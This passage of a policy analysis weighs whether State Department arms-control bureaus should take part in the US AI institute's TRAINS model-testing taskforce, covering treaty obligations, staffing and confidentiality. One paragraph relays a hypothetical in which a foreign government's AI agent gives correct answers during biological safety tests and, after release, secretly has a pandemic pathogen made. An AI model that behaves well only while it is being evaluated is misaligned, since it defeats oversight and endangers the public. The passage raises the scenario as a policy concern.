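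A specialist from ADS or ISN could have helped with several questions before the experiment began:

- Can the United States defend every step as protective, including the choice of organism and the amount that the volunteers grow?
- Should it mention the program in the yearly declarations that members of the treaty exchange to build trust?
- What should American diplomats tell other governments if someone leaks the experiment?

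The last question matters most to the State Department, because its diplomats would have to answer the accusations and could hardly do so convincingly if they had first learned of the experiment from news reports.

Chemical tests raise similar questions. The chemical weapons treaty has an international organization with inspectors, so a misunderstanding could lead to formal questions about American facilities.

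Biden did not assign the State Department or its bureaus to write the roadmap. He told those writing it to consult the Pentagon "and other relevant agencies". It would have been sensible to read this as including State, but officials could also have complied by consulting the Pentagon and two offices that had nothing to do with treaties.

It is not publicly known whether the agencies wrote the roadmap or, if they did, whom they consulted. Good evidence that the State Department took part would be written comments on a draft from its treaty experts, or a rule that those experts review any test involving laboratory work. The Pentagon also has people who check its programs against arms-control treaties, so the agencies could have got competent legal advice without the State Department, but they would have lacked its diplomats' view of how other governments were likely to react.

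### How much the silence proves

NIST's first list of TRAINS members does not include the State Department, so State was probably not a founding member. An agency's absence from a record is good evidence only when its participation would probably have been recorded. In this case, NIST would almost certainly have named State, because it wanted to show how much of the government had joined and even named the National Institutes of Health.

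DiNanno's testimony is weaker evidence. He never mentioned the institute, the Commerce Department or TRAINS in his 21-page prepared statement, although he was describing his bureaus' achievements to senators who control their funding. But he had five bureaus to cover, along with nuclear treaties, drug cartels and submarines, so he could easily have left out two specialists attending a monthly taskforce meeting.

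A rough calculation shows how little his silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thought there was a 30% chance that the bureaus took part in testing by 2026, and that DiNanno would have mentioned it one time in five if they had. After reading the testimony, that person should put the chance at

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%.

Job notices, budget requests and statements at treaty meetings could reveal more than testimony, because they describe routine work. A notice for an ET job working with the institute's testers would be fairly strong evidence. So would a budget request for staff to join TRAINS, or a speech in Geneva that drew on an American test of a model's biological knowledge.

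The absence of public mentions shows almost nothing about secret assignments. The 2024 memorandum had a classified annex, which Biden described as covering, among other things, how to counter adversaries' use of AI. The annex could well have assigned work to the State Department, but Biden's description fits sanctions, warnings to allies and intelligence operations better than it fits tests of American models, so that work would not necessarily have involved testing.

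The State Department had to send the President a yearly report that also covered any work under the annex. If the department wrote it, the unpublished report should show whether the arms-control bureaus had any part in that work. The requirement does not prove that State had a secret task, since Biden used the same sentence for seven agencies and offices.

Congress could ask the institute whether anyone from the State Department belongs to TRAINS, which bureau they come from and whether they see test results. The answers would not reveal any findings about a model.

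The bureaus' absence would also fit an old pattern. According to former officials Schwartz and Wier, both Republican and Democratic administrations have often bypassed the under secretary for arms control and given important negotiations to special envoys, who sometimes ignored the department's own experts. Schwartz and Wier also say that the department's country and regional staff have more influence than its specialists in subjects like nonproliferation.

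Similarly, the State Department's arms-control officials did not lead the American delegation to the first official talks between the United States and China on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an official from the National Security Council and State's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology led it. China sent its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, although the ministry also has an arms-control department. Given who led the talks with the government's main rival, it would not be surprising if nobody thought to invite State's arms controllers to a technical taskforce.

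### Reasons to include them

The bureaus know about treaties and about how governments and smugglers try to get weapons. DiNanno reported that ACN had sent over 100 diplomatic messages to stop shipments that would have helped others build illicit missiles. ACN also helps screen foreign investments and visa applications for attempts to get sensitive American technology.

This experience could make the tests more realistic. A test of scientific knowledge might show that a model can explain how to make a chemical. People who track illegal purchases could tell the testers whether that explanation would help a real buyer, or whether buyers usually fail for another reason, such as being unable to get the equipment. The intelligence agencies know some of this too, but ACN's staff also deal with the foreign governments and companies involved.

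The bureaus could also act on findings that the institute cannot use by itself. Hopkins describes a scenario in which a foreign government builds an AI agent that gives correct answers during the institute's biological tests. After its release, the agent waits until a scientist asks for something fairly harmless and then has a pandemic pathogen made instead. The institute might discover the trick but could do little about the government responsible. The State Department could warn allies, confront that government and raise the matter under the biological weapons treaty.

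The Asia Society argues more broadly for bringing technical experts and diplomats together. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which authority lies mostly with people who cannot test models. In its view, the Geneva channel failed to survive the change of president mainly because generalists ran it without the backing of institutions that had technical skill and authority over frontier models.

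The Asia Society calls the arms-control bureau the "natural home" for the arms-control part of a new dialogue with China, though it uses the name ADS for a bureau that the department had merged into ACN in 2025. It also thinks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subjects for early technical exchanges, because neither country wants dangerous abilities to spread. China's framework for AI safety covers the misuse of AI for such weapons. An American negotiator would need to know what US tests had found on these subjects before deciding what to offer or ask for.

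### Reasons to leave them out

The Asia Society also warns that an arms-control framework may prove unworkable for an agreement between the two countries on how to test and release frontier models, because so much money is at stake. Unlike nuclear missiles, which governments own and can promise to limit, the leading AI models belong to private companies that sell them to millions of customers and update them frequently.

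Some experts doubt that arms control can deal with the biological danger either. Lewis (2026) dismisses proposals for a treaty on AI-assisted biological weapons as "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article on the website of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. If Lewis is right, there is less reason to give treaty negotiators a place in the tests. But there are still other reasons to include them, since the United States already belongs to the existing treaties and may have to explain its tests to other members.

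Confidentiality is a more practical objection. Developers might share less with the institute if their results also went to officials who negotiate with foreign governments, even if those officials had security clearances and never passed anything on. The institute could avoid much of this problem by showing the bureaus its plans and general conclusions instead of a company's detailed results.

The institute also has few people to spare. The America First Policy Institute puts the office's full-time staff at only 20 to 30 and describes it as struggling to keep up with requests from other agencies. Every new partner needs briefings and meetings, which take scientists' time away from testing models. An office this small should probably choose partners that can supply scientists or computers, whereas the bureaus would mainly offer advice.

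The bureaus have their own shortages. According to Schwartz and Wier, their under secretary had the smallest personal staff of any policy under secretary in the 2024 fiscal year, and the next-smallest was almost 50% larger. The reorganization also gave the under secretary two existing bureaus, one that works on terrorism and one that works on drugs and crime. This makes the job more powerful, but the under secretary has to divide their attention between AI testing and many other subjects.

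ET would be the more natural partner for work on AI, but it is new. When the bureau launched, the department had not disclosed its budget, its staffing or how it would coordinate with CISA and the NSA, according to Expert Insights' *US Launches Bureau Of Emerging Threats*. Both agencies are members of TRAINS, so ET's dealings with them would be a good clue to whether it is connected with the taskforce. Damon Small, a security executive quoted in the article, was concerned about where the bureau would get its expertise.

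The America First Policy Institute thinks ET lacks congressional authorization and influence over other agencies, and it wants Congress to provide both. It treats ET and the AI institute as two separate centers for anticipating developments in AI. It also proposes that the AI institute send a quarterly report on international competition in AI, with a classified annex, to senior officials, including cabinet secretaries. The secretary of state would get a copy and could pass it to the bureaus. That would be an easy way to inform them without adding anyone to the testing, though the report would be more about competition than weapons.

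Congress has considered giving the under secretary's job a firmer legal basis. The House bill *H.R. 5247* (2025), introduced by Representative Keith Self, would create an under secretary for international security affairs, whose responsibilities would include arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament. Such a law could make it harder for a future secretary of state to break up the bureaus again. It would not by itself give the bureaus access to the institute's tests, because the institute belongs to another department.

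### A limited role

The arguments for including the bureaus are strongest when a classified test involves chemical or biological laboratory work, when a finding concerns a foreign government, or when American officials are about to discuss test results with another country. The bureaus have little to add when the institute measures how well a model solves hacking challenges or writes software.

A sensible arrangement would therefore let ACN comment on plans for sensitive chemical and biological tests, and give ET short summaries of findings about foreign models. One or two officials with the right clearances could do most of this work without needing to see every company's results.

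The institute could offer this without a new law, because it chairs TRAINS and can invite other agencies to its meetings. But the Energy Department and Homeland Security would also have to cooperate, since the institute does not control their classified tests. A presidential instruction requiring consultation with ACN would be more reliable than an invitation, and it would give Congress a definite requirement to check.
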